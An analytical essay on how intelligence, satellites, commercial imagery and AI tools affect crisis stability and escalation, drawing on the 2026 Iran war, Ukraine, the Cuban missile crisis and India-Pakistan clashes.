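A state may try to hide its forces and leaders if it suspects a rival can see them. After the killings of June 2025, Iran restricted its security guards' use of mobile phones. Israeli officials said this hindered them only temporarily, since guards still checked their phones after their shifts. In March 2026 Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected members of the assembly choosing Khamenei's successor to gather, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official said the aim was to prevent the meeting, not to kill the members.

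Khamenei had tunnels and bunkers beneath his compound but stayed above ground, even after negotiations had broken off and a large American force had arrived. Israeli officials could not explain why. Dispersing aircraft and missiles usually makes a crisis more stable, but hiding leaders makes it harder to negotiate with their government, because they cannot safely use a telephone. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, was largely isolated for his protection in the first month of the war and made decisions only "from time to time", according to an Israeli official.

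The weaker side can also let local commanders fire without orders if they lose contact with the capital, as some players in Schneider's crisis games did. This can deter a deliberate attack, because an attacker that knows about the arrangement gains less by killing the leaders. But it makes an accidental war more likely, because a commander might mistake a broken cable for an attack. A commander might also keep fighting after the two governments have agreed to stop.

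Firing first is the most dangerous response. ProPublica reports that in June 2025 Israel destroyed about half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80 percent of its launchers. A state that expects such losses has a strong reason to fire its missiles early. Yet Iran did not fire first in June 2025 or in February 2026. A much weaker state may prefer to hope that the attack never comes, because firing first would ensure a war it would probably lose. The danger is probably greater between rivals of similar strength.

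Buying similar tools would only partly help. Chinese companies already sell AI analysis of satellite images, but Iran could see the American build-up without it. Iran's disadvantage came from spies and hacked networks, and buying AI tools would not give it a spy in Netanyahu's office. Software that searched its own networks for intruders would be more useful. In July 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, admitted that the leak that exposed its leaders "likely still exists", according to Israel National News' *Iran FM admits suspected Israeli intelligence leak inside regime likely still exists* (2026). If so, a state with good access to an enemy's secrets may keep it for longer than it fears, which would give it less reason to strike before losing it.

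AI can help defenders as well as spies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* reports that America's National Security Agency has used versions of Anthropic's Mythos model both to test American networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones. Over time, better defence should leave a rival with fewer stolen secrets that would make an attack worthwhile. But while the rival still has access, better defence makes that access less likely to last, which can tempt the rival to attack before losing it. In the earlier example, A keeps talking if it has an 80 percent chance of keeping its access for a month. If B's new software cuts that chance to 50 percent, A attacks. A country repairing its networks in a crisis would therefore do better to work quickly and avoid alerting the rival that its access is about to end.

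AI could also improve deception. According to Lonergan, the American researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", making the battlefield harder to understand. Suppose B has ten launchers and ten decoys, and A has ten missiles, each of which destroys what it hits. If A can tell the launchers from the decoys, it can destroy every launcher. If it cannot, it will destroy five on average, leaving five that can fire back.

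Decoys deter A only if A knows that it cannot tell them from real targets. If they fool A completely, it may attack confidently and be surprised by the reply. B is safer if A knows there are decoys but not which ones they are. Deception also helps attackers, as the fake summons to the Iranian bunker showed, and AI makes such messages easier to write. Geist has a good argument against the idea that the battlefield must become transparent, but confusion does not necessarily make an attack less likely.

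### Would states attack to stop a rival's superintelligence?

AI research could itself create a window of opportunity. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's project if it came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival might come to dominate them or lose control of the AI, and they would accept neither risk. The sabotage would be a preventive attack, carried out through cyberattacks or, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope that fear of sabotage would discourage any state from trying to dominate the others.

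For this to work, states must be able to see how close a rival is. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate how much computing it does. But a building used to train an ordinary chatbot can look the same from above as one used to train a much more dangerous system. To tell the difference, a government would probably need spies or hackers inside the project, and they could lose that access at any time.

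Lonergan doubts that states could deter the development of superintelligence. A government cannot make a clear threat against something it cannot describe, or without reliable signs that a rival is about to reach a critical point. The case for deterrence also assumes a visible threshold, and that a state that crosses it will put the new system to effective military use. If everyone believes that superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be enough to stop them from pursuing it. She accepts that threats against chips, data centres and their power supply might influence a rival, but thinks deterring particular military uses of AI is more realistic.

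Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that a state would strike first. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to destroy the programme. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a preventive attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself very quickly. On this view, clearer intelligence about a rival's progress could make war more likely.

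Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make an attack less likely. That expectation looks less convincing now that CIA director Ratcliffe has said it would not be misplaced to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". American experts estimate that China's most advanced models are perhaps six months or less behind those of the United States. When the gap is that small, an estimate that is wrong by a few months could persuade a government that it was about to lose the race or had one last chance to stop its rival.

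Debs and Monteiro's argument that visibility keeps the peace depends on a credible threat of attack. If neither the United States nor China believes the other would bomb its data centres, neither would have to slow its AI development, however closely each watched the other's progress. Cyber sabotage is more plausible, since it is cheaper and easier to deny. But a government whose training runs kept failing might not know whether a rival or its own engineers had caused the failures.

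## Are satellites and sensors likely to be the first targets in a crisis?

A state that fears a rival's intelligence can try to blind the sensors that supply it. The United States did this to Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, called space and cyber forces the "first movers" in the attack and said they had disrupted Iran's sensor and communications networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*.

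The more an army depends on its sensors, the more its enemy gains by disabling them early. Suppose A's chance of winning a war against B is 0.7 if its satellites work and 0.45 if B disables them before the fighting starts. The first-mover gap is then 0.25. If the two sides' combined losses from war equal 0.2 of the value of what they are disputing, the gap exceeds those losses and there is no bargaining range, meaning no settlement that both sides prefer to attacking first. If A learned to fight with aircraft, ground radars and cables instead, and its chance of winning after such an attack rose to 0.6, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and there would be a bargaining range again.

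The Heritage Foundation's *America’s Space Infrastructure* argues that growing American and Chinese reliance on satellites could start a war that neither country wants, because each would be tempted to strike the other's satellites first. AI-enabled intelligence adds to this reliance, because an army whose software searches thousands of images a day can't return to its old methods within an hour of losing the images.

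But disabling a rival's sensors also warns it, because officers who lose their data will probably raise the alert that the attacker hoped to avoid. An attacker who needs surprise therefore has good reason to leave the sensors alone until just before the main attack. Attacks on sensors should be more common at the very start of a war than in the weeks of crisis before it.

### Ways to blind a sensor

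The table runs roughly from the attacks that are easiest to reverse to those that are hardest:

| Attack | Can the victim recover? | Who notices? | What the victim can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming a radio link | Yes, when the jamming stops | The victim, at once | Someone wants to cut off this area now, which is routine in many wars |
| Dazzling a camera with a laser | Usually, though a strong laser can do permanent damage | Mainly the victim | Someone below may be hiding something, or only testing a laser |
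| Feeding in false data | Yes, after discovering it | Nobody, if it works | Nothing at first, and later that older data may be false too |
| Breaking into computers | Often, after days or weeks of repairs | Perhaps nobody for months | Very little, since spying and sabotage begin the same way |
| Bombing a radar or ground station | Only by rebuilding, which can take years | Everyone | The attacker accepts open war |
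| Destroying a satellite | No, and the debris can stay in orbit for decades | Everyone who tracks satellites | The attacker accepts open war and harm to other countries' satellites |

Reversible attacks do less damage, but they are more tempting to use and harder to interpret. In 2006 the director of the National Reconnaissance Office confirmed that a Chinese laser had lit up an American satellite. The laser did no serious harm, and outsiders could not tell whether China had meant to blind the satellite or only to measure its distance.

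False data may be the most serious threat to AI-enabled intelligence, because software that receives it keeps producing confident reports. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* says that interference with satellite navigation affected 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz between 28 February and 30 April 2026, and that some appeared to be where they were not. A program trained on those months of data to recognize normal shipping would have learned some patterns that never existed. Cline (2026), in *This Is an Every-Service Problem*, argues that an enemy does not need to decide faster than the United States if it can make American officers distrust what they see. Cline, an army strategist working at US Space Command, thinks this distrust is now the main aim of America's adversaries in space. That is hard to verify, but jamming and spoofing (sending false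 signals) are far more common than physical attacks on satellites.

### A satellite goes silent

Suppose states A and B are both moving warships towards a disputed strait, and one of A's satellites, which photographs B's ports, stops responding. It may have broken down. B may also have disabled it, either to show what it could do if A continued or to hide its ports before an attack.

If A wrongly assumes a fault, it may lose ships and aircraft that it could have moved, but if it wrongly assumes an attack, it may start the war itself. If B meant to send a signal, A could answer by dazzling one of B's satellites. But if A's satellite had only broken down, B would take this for an unprovoked attack.

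The number of satellites that go silent on the same day helps A judge whether B attacked them. Suppose A has ten satellites watching the area, each with a 0.2 percent chance of failing on any given day. Suppose there is also a 0.5 percent chance that B disables one that day, and a 0.5 percent chance that it disables two. If one satellite goes silent, the chance that B is responsible is about 20 percent. If two go silent, it is more than 95 percent, because two separate faults on the same day are very unlikely. However, a solar storm or a bad software update can also silence two satellites at once. If the daily chance of that is also 0.5 percent, the chance that B is responsible for two silent satellites falls to about 50 percent.

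A's best response is to look for other evidence. Telescopes and radars on the ground can show whether the satellite is intact and whether another object has approached it. Engineers can check for solar storms and recent software changes. Aircraft can look at the ports. Some of these checks take hours, and A may be reluctant to wait because it has lost its view of the ports. A's warning software also needs to record that the pictures are missing, because otherwise it could treat an area with no pictures as an area with no ships and report that all is calm.

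SpaceNews describes a wargame, run by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, in which American satellites stop working. The president authorises a secret cyberattack that disables the Chinese satellite believed to be responsible. China immediately blames the United States, and American commanders prepare for a counterattack in space. The organisers concluded that combat in space can set off combat on Earth. Because they wrote the scenario, the game shows a plausible path to war but is weak evidence of how likely that path is.

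Misunderstanding is more likely when each side already expects the worst. A RAND study for the US Space Force found that Russia's suspicion of American intentions in space pushes its military towards a hair-trigger posture and makes it harder for the two countries to talk in a crisis, according to Breaking Defense's *Fearing US hostility, Russia could escalate early in a space conflict* (2025).

### Sensors that serve two kinds of war

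A satellite going silent would be much more frightening if it was one that detects missile launches. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment explains, in a study quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, that American early-warning satellites looked only for nuclear-armed missiles until the mid-1980s. These satellites now also support conventional operations, for example by helping missile defences locate their targets.

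Even an enemy fighting only a conventional war has reason to attack satellites. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gives the example that Russia could disable them to help its non-nuclear missiles get past defences in Europe. He says this would look to Washington as if Russia were "preparing for nuclear war".

The attacker may also misjudge how much a satellite matters to its owner. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that China, Russia and the United States differ in how closely they have tied their satellites to their nuclear forces. A Russian planner could assume that the United States uses a satellite as Russia would, and attack it without realising how alarming this would be. Separate satellites for nuclear warning would reduce the danger, but they would cost more, and the rival would have to believe they really were separate.

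### What happened in Ukraine and Russia

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They wiped the software on tens of thousands of modems on the ground but left the satellite alone. The attack also cut off customers elsewhere in Europe and interrupted the remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. In May, the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

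This fits the expectation that attackers blind their victims just before they strike. The benefit was probably smaller than Russia hoped. A senior Ukrainian cyber official first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had relied mainly on landlines. The attack also did not widen the war, although it harmed civilians in NATO countries, whose governments responded by naming Russia as the attacker.

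Since then, Russia and Ukraine have both routinely jammed satellite navigation and communications. Clayton Swope of CSIS said in the center's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) that states now do many things to satellites that they would not have dared to try during the Cold War. He worries that they keep going further because nobody stops them, and that no clear line protects the satellites that matter for nuclear war.

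In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. Satellite images in TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* show debris around it. Days later, Ukraine sent a drone towards another warning radar, near Orsk. Russia's published nuclear policy allowed it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked sites that its nuclear forces needed in order to respond, and American officials told reporters they were worried.

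Russia did not respond to the drone strike by using nuclear weapons or attacking American warning radars. But the drones damaged the radar's south-west face, which points away from the shortest route for American land-based missiles, and Russia had no reason to expect a nuclear strike from Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons. The outcome is therefore only mildly reassuring about a crisis between two nuclear powers. It does show that a government can lose part of its warning system and still recognise that the attack is conventional.

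### Radars and satellites in the war with Iran

Iran attacked its enemies' sensors from the first day of the 2026 war. It hit a large American-made warning radar in Qatar, and Qatar's defence ministry confirmed that the radar had been a target, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*. The Aviationist (2026) reports that ground photographs published in April suggest heavier damage than satellite images had shown.

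In *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026) counted at least ten radar sites that Iranian drones or missiles appeared to have hit by mid-March. A Jordanian source confirmed to them that one was a radar that guides THAAD, an American missile-defence system. Manufacturers had built only 16 of these radars for all customers, according to TWZ. A cheap drone can disable one because a radar can't work behind thick concrete.

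The effect on missile defence is less certain. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Beaule and colleagues that losing one such radar leaves a defender "just partially blinded", because others can share what they detect. In the United Arab Emirates, the share of missiles and drones that got through rose from about 5 percent until 9 March to 25 percent on 10 March. But the country's two radar sites had visible damage from the start of the war, so their loss alone does not explain a jump ten days later. The country then stopped publishing complete figures.

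Hackers who targeted space companies and agencies during the US-Israel-Iran war always got in through ground systems and office computers, and no satellite in orbit appears to have been harmed by the hacking, according to Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026). Israel's military said it had bombed the control centre of Khayyam, an Iranian imaging satellite (AFP, *Israel military says struck Iran Guards 'space force' HQ*, 2026), and destroyed a site where Iran was developing ways to attack satellites (Fabian, *IDF says it destroyed Iranian space facility that worked on 'attacking satellites'*).

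Iran still obtained imagery from Russia and China after these strikes, as Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, pointed out at the CSIS discussion. To stop this by force, the United States would have had to interfere with the satellites of two nuclear powers. It imposed sanctions on Chinese companies instead. Iran also warned that it would act against companies providing satellite links and countries with ground stations, according to *The US says it destroyed Iran's space command*.

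The wars in Ukraine and Iran support the prediction that sensors will be early targets. They give much less support to the fear that attacks on sensors start wars, because in both cases the attacker had already decided to fight. They also cannot show how much such attacks escalated the Iran war, because both sides were already bombing each other heavily. The hardest test of the theory would be a crisis between the United States and China or Russia in which both sides depended on satellites and neither had yet decided to fight.

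The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) finds that 13 countries are developing ways to attack satellites, but that only non-destructive ones are being used in active conflicts. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in tests. Such tests have left 2,773 tracked pieces of debris in orbit. Samson thinks that fear of creating more debris has helped deter destructive attacks, because the attacker's own satellites would have to fly through it.

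### Do large constellations help?

An attacker with 20 accurate missiles could destroy a system of ten satellites and have ten missiles left, but it could destroy only 2 percent of a network of 1,000. If A's intelligence came from a network that large, its chance of winning after B struck first would be much closer to 0.7 than to 0.45, and B would have little reason to strike. The loss of one satellite would also be less alarming, because A could still watch B's ports with the others.

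The war in Ukraine supports this argument. Russia has repeatedly jammed Starlink, SpaceX's network of thousands of communications satellites, but has caused only local and temporary outages. SpaceX often responded within hours by changing its software.

A large satellite network can still have a single weak point, and Starlink has lost service without any damage to its satellites. In July 2025 a software failure took it down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. In January 2026 Iran sent false navigation signals that prevented Starlink terminals from determining their location, and many Iranians lost their connection until a fix arrived.

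Large constellations could also push a desperate enemy towards setting off a nuclear weapon in orbit, which is probably the only quick way to disable thousands of satellites. American intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for this purpose, according to CSIS's *A New Era*. Vladimir Putin has denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space, which a 1967 treaty forbids. Defense One's *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026) reports that the American military held a wargame on this threat with allies and companies in March 2026.

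Such an explosion would also damage the attacker's own satellites and those of neutral countries. China relies heavily on satellites and would lose a great deal, while Russia relies on them less and North Korea hardly at all. Large constellations should therefore make relations more stable between countries that depend on space to a similar degree, but they may help less against an enemy with little in orbit to lose.

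Companies own many of these satellites. Whitman Cobb, in *The Many Restraints of Commercial Space*, argues that this discourages war, because commercial satellites make targeting more complicated and an attack on them would harm the world economy. But when a company's satellites serve an army, the enemy has a military reason to attack them. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets.

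ICEYE, a Finnish company, supplies Ukraine with radar images. In May 2026 Swope said that four Russian satellites launched in April had moved into the same orbital plane as one of ICEYE's. Such a move takes a lot of fuel and has no obvious civilian purpose. He found the move threatening but did not know what the satellites were for. If one of them disabled the ICEYE satellite, Finland and its NATO allies would have to decide whether Russia had attacked a company, a supplier to Ukraine or a member of the alliance. Commercial ownership may make attacks less likely while making it harder for allies to agree on a response.

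### The rule that lapsed in February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry also ended the two countries' Cold War promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as the satellites that checked compliance.

The promise covered satellites only in their role of checking the treaty, but a satellite that photographs missile bases can also photograph tanks. In practice, the promise therefore gave some legal protection to satellites that were also used for conventional war. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* explains that the promise also made each government more confident that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems. If a warning satellite goes blind now, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun.

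Until New START ended, either side could also take a complaint to the treaty's commission. A government that found a laser pointed at its satellite could call this a violation and ask for an explanation without having to prove hostile intent.

The loss is easy to exaggerate. The rule never bound China, and a state that had decided to start a nuclear war would have ignored it. It was most useful when neither side wanted war but one was tempted to test what it could get away with.

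In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, but without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The organisation's *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would restore the promise not to interfere.

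In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement, with no expiry date, to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if that interference could create a risk of nuclear war. If a warning satellite stopped transmitting, Washington would have to notify Moscow before it knew who was to blame. China is not a party to the agreement.

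## Does public satellite imagery make crises harder to settle?

Washington can tell Moscow privately that a warning satellite has gone silent, so neither government has to look tough in front of its own public. Commercial sensing, meaning the satellite pictures, ship tracks and similar data that companies sell or publish, makes such matters harder to keep private. An amateur can now post a picture of a deployment that both governments would rather ignore. Leaders have often resisted the resulting pressure to look tough, although some of the best-known pictures appeared only after the most dangerous days had passed.

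### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones for most of the Korean War. By early 1952, American intelligence had concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way and that up to 30,000 Russians were involved (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*). Yet the US government did not tell the American public, and the documents came out only about half a century later.

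Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, attributes this silence to both governments' fear of a larger war. If President Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing American airmen, many Americans would have demanded revenge. The Soviet effort to hide the pilots also gave Truman some evidence that Moscow did not want a wider war, since a government that wanted one would have had less reason to hide them. Carson uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's metaphor of the "backstage" for the part of a conflict that rivals can see but their publics cannot.

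Carson thinks that refusing to acknowledge a covert operation still reduces the risk of escalation after the operation has been exposed, though less than real secrecy does, because an open admission challenges the other side to respond. In the 1980s, for example, newspapers reported widely on American aid to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army, but Washington did not officially acknowledge it.

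Carson's explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, according to the political scientist John Schuessler in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). Schuessler points out that the great powers could tolerate losing these wars, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, suggests that autocracies may both take more risks and find it easier to keep secrets. That could produce the pattern Carson found even if fear of escalation did not motivate the secrecy. Carson replies that many kinds of government have used secrecy.

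### Six days in October 1962

Kennedy learned about the missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and told the public on 22 October. At first he and most of his advisers expected to bomb the sites. By the weekend he had chosen a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. In a television interview that December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if forced to act within 24 hours.

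Kennedy kept the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days. He continued campaigning for the midterm elections, and on 18 October he received the Soviet foreign minister without mentioning the photographs. When The New York Times worked out much of the story, he persuaded the paper to delay publishing it.

The settlement depended on another secret. On 27 October the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as Moscow never called this part of a deal. Khrushchev accepted the next day, though in public he got only a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. The missiles left Turkey by the end of April 1963, but Kennedy's former speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, did not confirm the bargain until 1989.

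If commercial imaging satellites had existed in 1962, a company might have photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba and published the pictures before Kennedy had met his advisers. He would then have faced public demands for an attack when he was most inclined to order one. But Khrushchev was counting on hiding the missiles, so he might not have sent them at all.

Public satellite imagery would have done less to expose the trade that helped end the Cuban missile crisis. Images could have shown missiles leaving Turkey, but not Robert Kennedy's promise to the Soviet ambassador that they would be removed. Public imagery therefore threatens private deliberation more than private concessions, unless the concession is visible, such as pulling troops back from a border before a leader has prepared the public for it.

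Keeping the trade secret also did harm. Many Americans believed that Kennedy had won by firmness alone, which was a misleading lesson for later crises. Vice President Johnson, who would soon face decisions about Vietnam, apparently did not know about the trade.

### What exposure does to a leader's choices

Suppose a state can secretly move missile launchers into a disputed area. It gains 2 if its rival ignores them and loses 3 if the rival retaliates. The rival's leader will ignore the launchers if only the two governments know about them, but will retaliate if the public finds out. If the probability that the public finds out is p, the state's expected payoff is 2(1 − p) − 3p, or 2 − 5p, so it moves the launchers whenever p is below 40 percent.

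If exposure is impossible, the state moves its launchers and nobody retaliates. If the chance is 30 percent, the state still moves them, and the rival retaliates three times in ten. If the chance is 50 percent, the state leaves them at home. On these assumptions, relations are most dangerous when exposure is fairly likely but not likely enough to discourage the move. AI could raise the chance of exposure into this range by helping a few researchers search areas that only a national agency could once have covered. Further progress could raise it enough to discourage the move.

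The example assumes that the public can force a leader to act. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) tested part of this assumption with survey experiments that compared commercial satellite images with similar information from a government. The commercial images changed people's opinions and, depending on what they showed, strengthened or weakened the effect of the government's information. Such images can therefore increase or reduce support for confrontation, but a change in survey answers does not show that a leader would give in to public pressure.

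Leaders have sometimes continued diplomacy after public satellite images contradicted their claims. After meeting Kim Jong-un in 2018, President Trump declared that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, researchers published commercial satellite images of 13 hidden missile bases, but Trump met Kim twice more in 2019.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, faced stronger pressure in June 2020, after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops. China did not announce any deaths of its own for eight months. Modi said that nobody had intruded into Indian territory, which made it easier to avoid a military response. Within days, commercial images showed new Chinese structures near the site of the clash. India banned dozens of Chinese apps and sent more troops to the border, but it did not attack, and the two armies' commanders continued to negotiate.

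A government may even welcome it when outsiders reveal a secret. In 2021, private researchers used satellite images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos in western China, and the American command in charge of nuclear weapons all but confirmed the find on Twitter. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos suggest in Good Authority that the US government had probably known already and kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher policy. They add that China may have wanted the silos to be seen, to make its arsenal look larger or harder to target.

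### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the months before February 2022, the United States and Britain deliberately published much of what they knew about Russia's plans:

| Date | What they disclosed | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia might attack early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops | Commercial images showed the troops, but not the plan |
| 22 January 2022 | Moscow was considering a former Ukrainian member of parliament as a new leader for Ukraine | Almost nothing |
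| 3 February | Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war | Almost nothing, and reporters complained about the lack of evidence |
| 16 February | Russia had added about 7,000 troops while claiming to withdraw some | Commercial images showed that large forces remained |

Many allies remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so it helped that companies could show them satellite pictures of the Russian army. Pictures from American spy satellites are classified, but allies and journalists can share commercial ones freely. Without commercial pictures, a space-industry analyst named Quilty told SpaceNews, American officials would have been "waving their hands" about the troops, with no way to prove they were there.

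Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments disagreed about Putin's intentions despite satellite images of the Russian buildup. French and German intelligence doubted until very late that he would order a full invasion, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. But the warnings gave governments time to prepare sanctions, and the allies imposed severe ones within days. Early and Gartzke note in 360info that some observers credit the images with making the international reaction faster and larger.

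The disclosures did not deter Putin, who expected to win even without surprise. President Biden had also said in December that he was not considering sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. Russia used the visible build-up to back a list of demands it presented to NATO.

Putin could still have called off the invasion of Ukraine after the United States publicly warned of it. He had denied any plan to invade, so he could have sent his troops home and mocked the Americans for their false alarm. A public warning leaves a leader this way out if he has denied the plan, but not if he has openly promised to carry out a threat.

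Accurate satellite images may have made the war in Ukraine harder to end. In April 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine had staged the killing of civilians in Bucha. Satellite images from March, when Russian troops held the town, showed bodies in the street. The images discredited Russia's denial and made a compromise with Moscow harder for Ukraine's leaders to defend. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since negotiators kept exchanging drafts until mid-April and were still far apart on security guarantees.

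### False victories in India and Pakistan

Better evidence could calm a crisis by correcting false claims. India and Pakistan have made many such claims, and commercial satellite images have shown several to be false.

After the Indian air strike near Balakot in February 2019, Indian officials said the bombs had killed a very large number of militants at a training camp. Pakistan said the bombs had hit an empty hillside. About a week later, Reuters published a Planet Labs image showing at least six of the camp's buildings still standing, with no obvious damage. Indian officials replied that the bombs were designed to go through a roof and explode inside, leaving only a small hole. Other analysts found signs of impacts in nearby woods.

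The image made India's claim of success much less believable, but it came too late to calm the crisis. Pakistan had already carried out its own air raid, shot down an Indian jet and returned the captured pilot. An earlier image might not have helped. Pakistan had said from the start that the bombs missed, and it retaliated anyway. India's doubtful claim probably made it easier for Modi to stop, because Indian voters might have demanded another strike if they had learned at once that the first had failed.

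In May 2025 the satellite images again came late. India and Pakistan each claimed to have seriously damaged the other's air bases. The New York Times found that India had hit several Pakistani bases but had done less damage than claimed. Pakistan said it had struck the Indian air base at Udhampur, but an image from 12 May, two days after the ceasefire began, showed no apparent damage there.

Satellite images released quickly would be most useful against rumours of a loss that people would want to avenge. During the same fighting, Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. The port authority denied it, but a picture of undamaged docks would have been harder to dismiss and might have reduced any demand in Pakistan for revenge. A picture that disproves a government's boast can make the fighting harder to end, because the government loses the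 success it was using as a reason to stop.

None of this works unless people believe the images. The researchers Melissa Hanham and Jeffrey Lewis, cited in Wilson's *More to See and More to Hide* (2021), warn that a state can respond to a damaging satellite image by flooding the media with false or confusing ones. In June 2026 ynet reported that AI-altered satellite images were being used to deceive people in the war with Iran. An image is easier to trust if several companies photographed the same place and anyone can compare their originals.

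### Chinese companies and the American build-up

MizarVision, the Chinese company that applies AI to satellite imagery, was posting pictures of American forces before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The pictures showed two aircraft carriers on the move and the number and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. Another company, Jing'an Technology, said it had compared ship and aircraft data over several days and recorded more than 100,000 American military movements.

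Some of these companies' claims were advertising. Jing'an posted what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then deleted it. American officials doubt that Jing'an can intercept such communications. MizarVision says it tracked the American build-up around Venezuela "months in advance", but the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January apparently surprised Beijing, which suggests that MizarVision had not worked out what the build-up was for.

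The posts probably did little to make the crisis harder to settle, because Washington wanted Iran to see the ships. They became more dangerous once Iran was choosing targets. When the United States sanctioned MizarVision and three other entities on 8 May, it said that some of them had supplied satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces, according to the State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026). It accused MizarVision of publishing images and another company, The Earth Eye, of providing them to Iran, VOA reported. It later accused an Iranian firm, Dadenegar, of using commercial Chinese imagery to help choose targets and assess damage, according to i24NEWS. These are claims by one side in a war, but those about The Earth Eye and Dadenegar describe a more direct link between imagery and Iranian targeting than MizarVision's public posts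 do.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the Inquirer that China's government can benefit from such companies and still disclaim responsibility for them. This arrangement may suit Washington too. In an autumn when Trump met Xi twice, the US could punish the companies without accusing China of joining the war. Commercial sensing can therefore create open secrets as well as expose them.

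### Who decides what the public sees

American imagery companies began holding back their pictures soon after the war started. Kruczek (2026), in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, describes how Planet Labs imposed a 96-hour delay on images of the Gulf on 6 March, then lengthened it to 14 days. On 4 April the company said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. The US government had requested this but not ordered it. Vantor said it was applying its own limits.

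Kener (2026) reported in *250,000 images show the scale of destruction in Iran*, published by the Israeli outlet Channel 7, that Planet restored access in July to about 250,000 images, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. By November, Planet was restricting images again at the government's request. According to Abdel-Ghani (2026) in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, the limits on American imagery by then covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

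The limits may have protected some troops, but Iran had other sources of images. According to a 2 December report by the Israeli news site NEWSru, Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, noted that China can easily supply pictures of the same places. In 2001 the United States could buy exclusive rights to the only sharp commercial images of Afghanistan, but there are now too many suppliers for that.

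Withholding the images also gave Iran more control over what the world saw. In May, The Washington Post found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites in the Gulf. The newspaper started with 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-linked media and checked 109 of them against freely available European images (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). The European images were good enough to test Iran's, but Iran had chosen which sites to show.

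If Americans know less about the damage to their bases, their president may find it easier not to retaliate, which is the kind of restraint Carson describes. But the same limits on imagery make it harder to investigate American strikes on civilians. Earlier commercial images had helped document the bombing of the school in Minab. The public may be unable to tell whether a government is restricting images to avoid escalation or to avoid blame.

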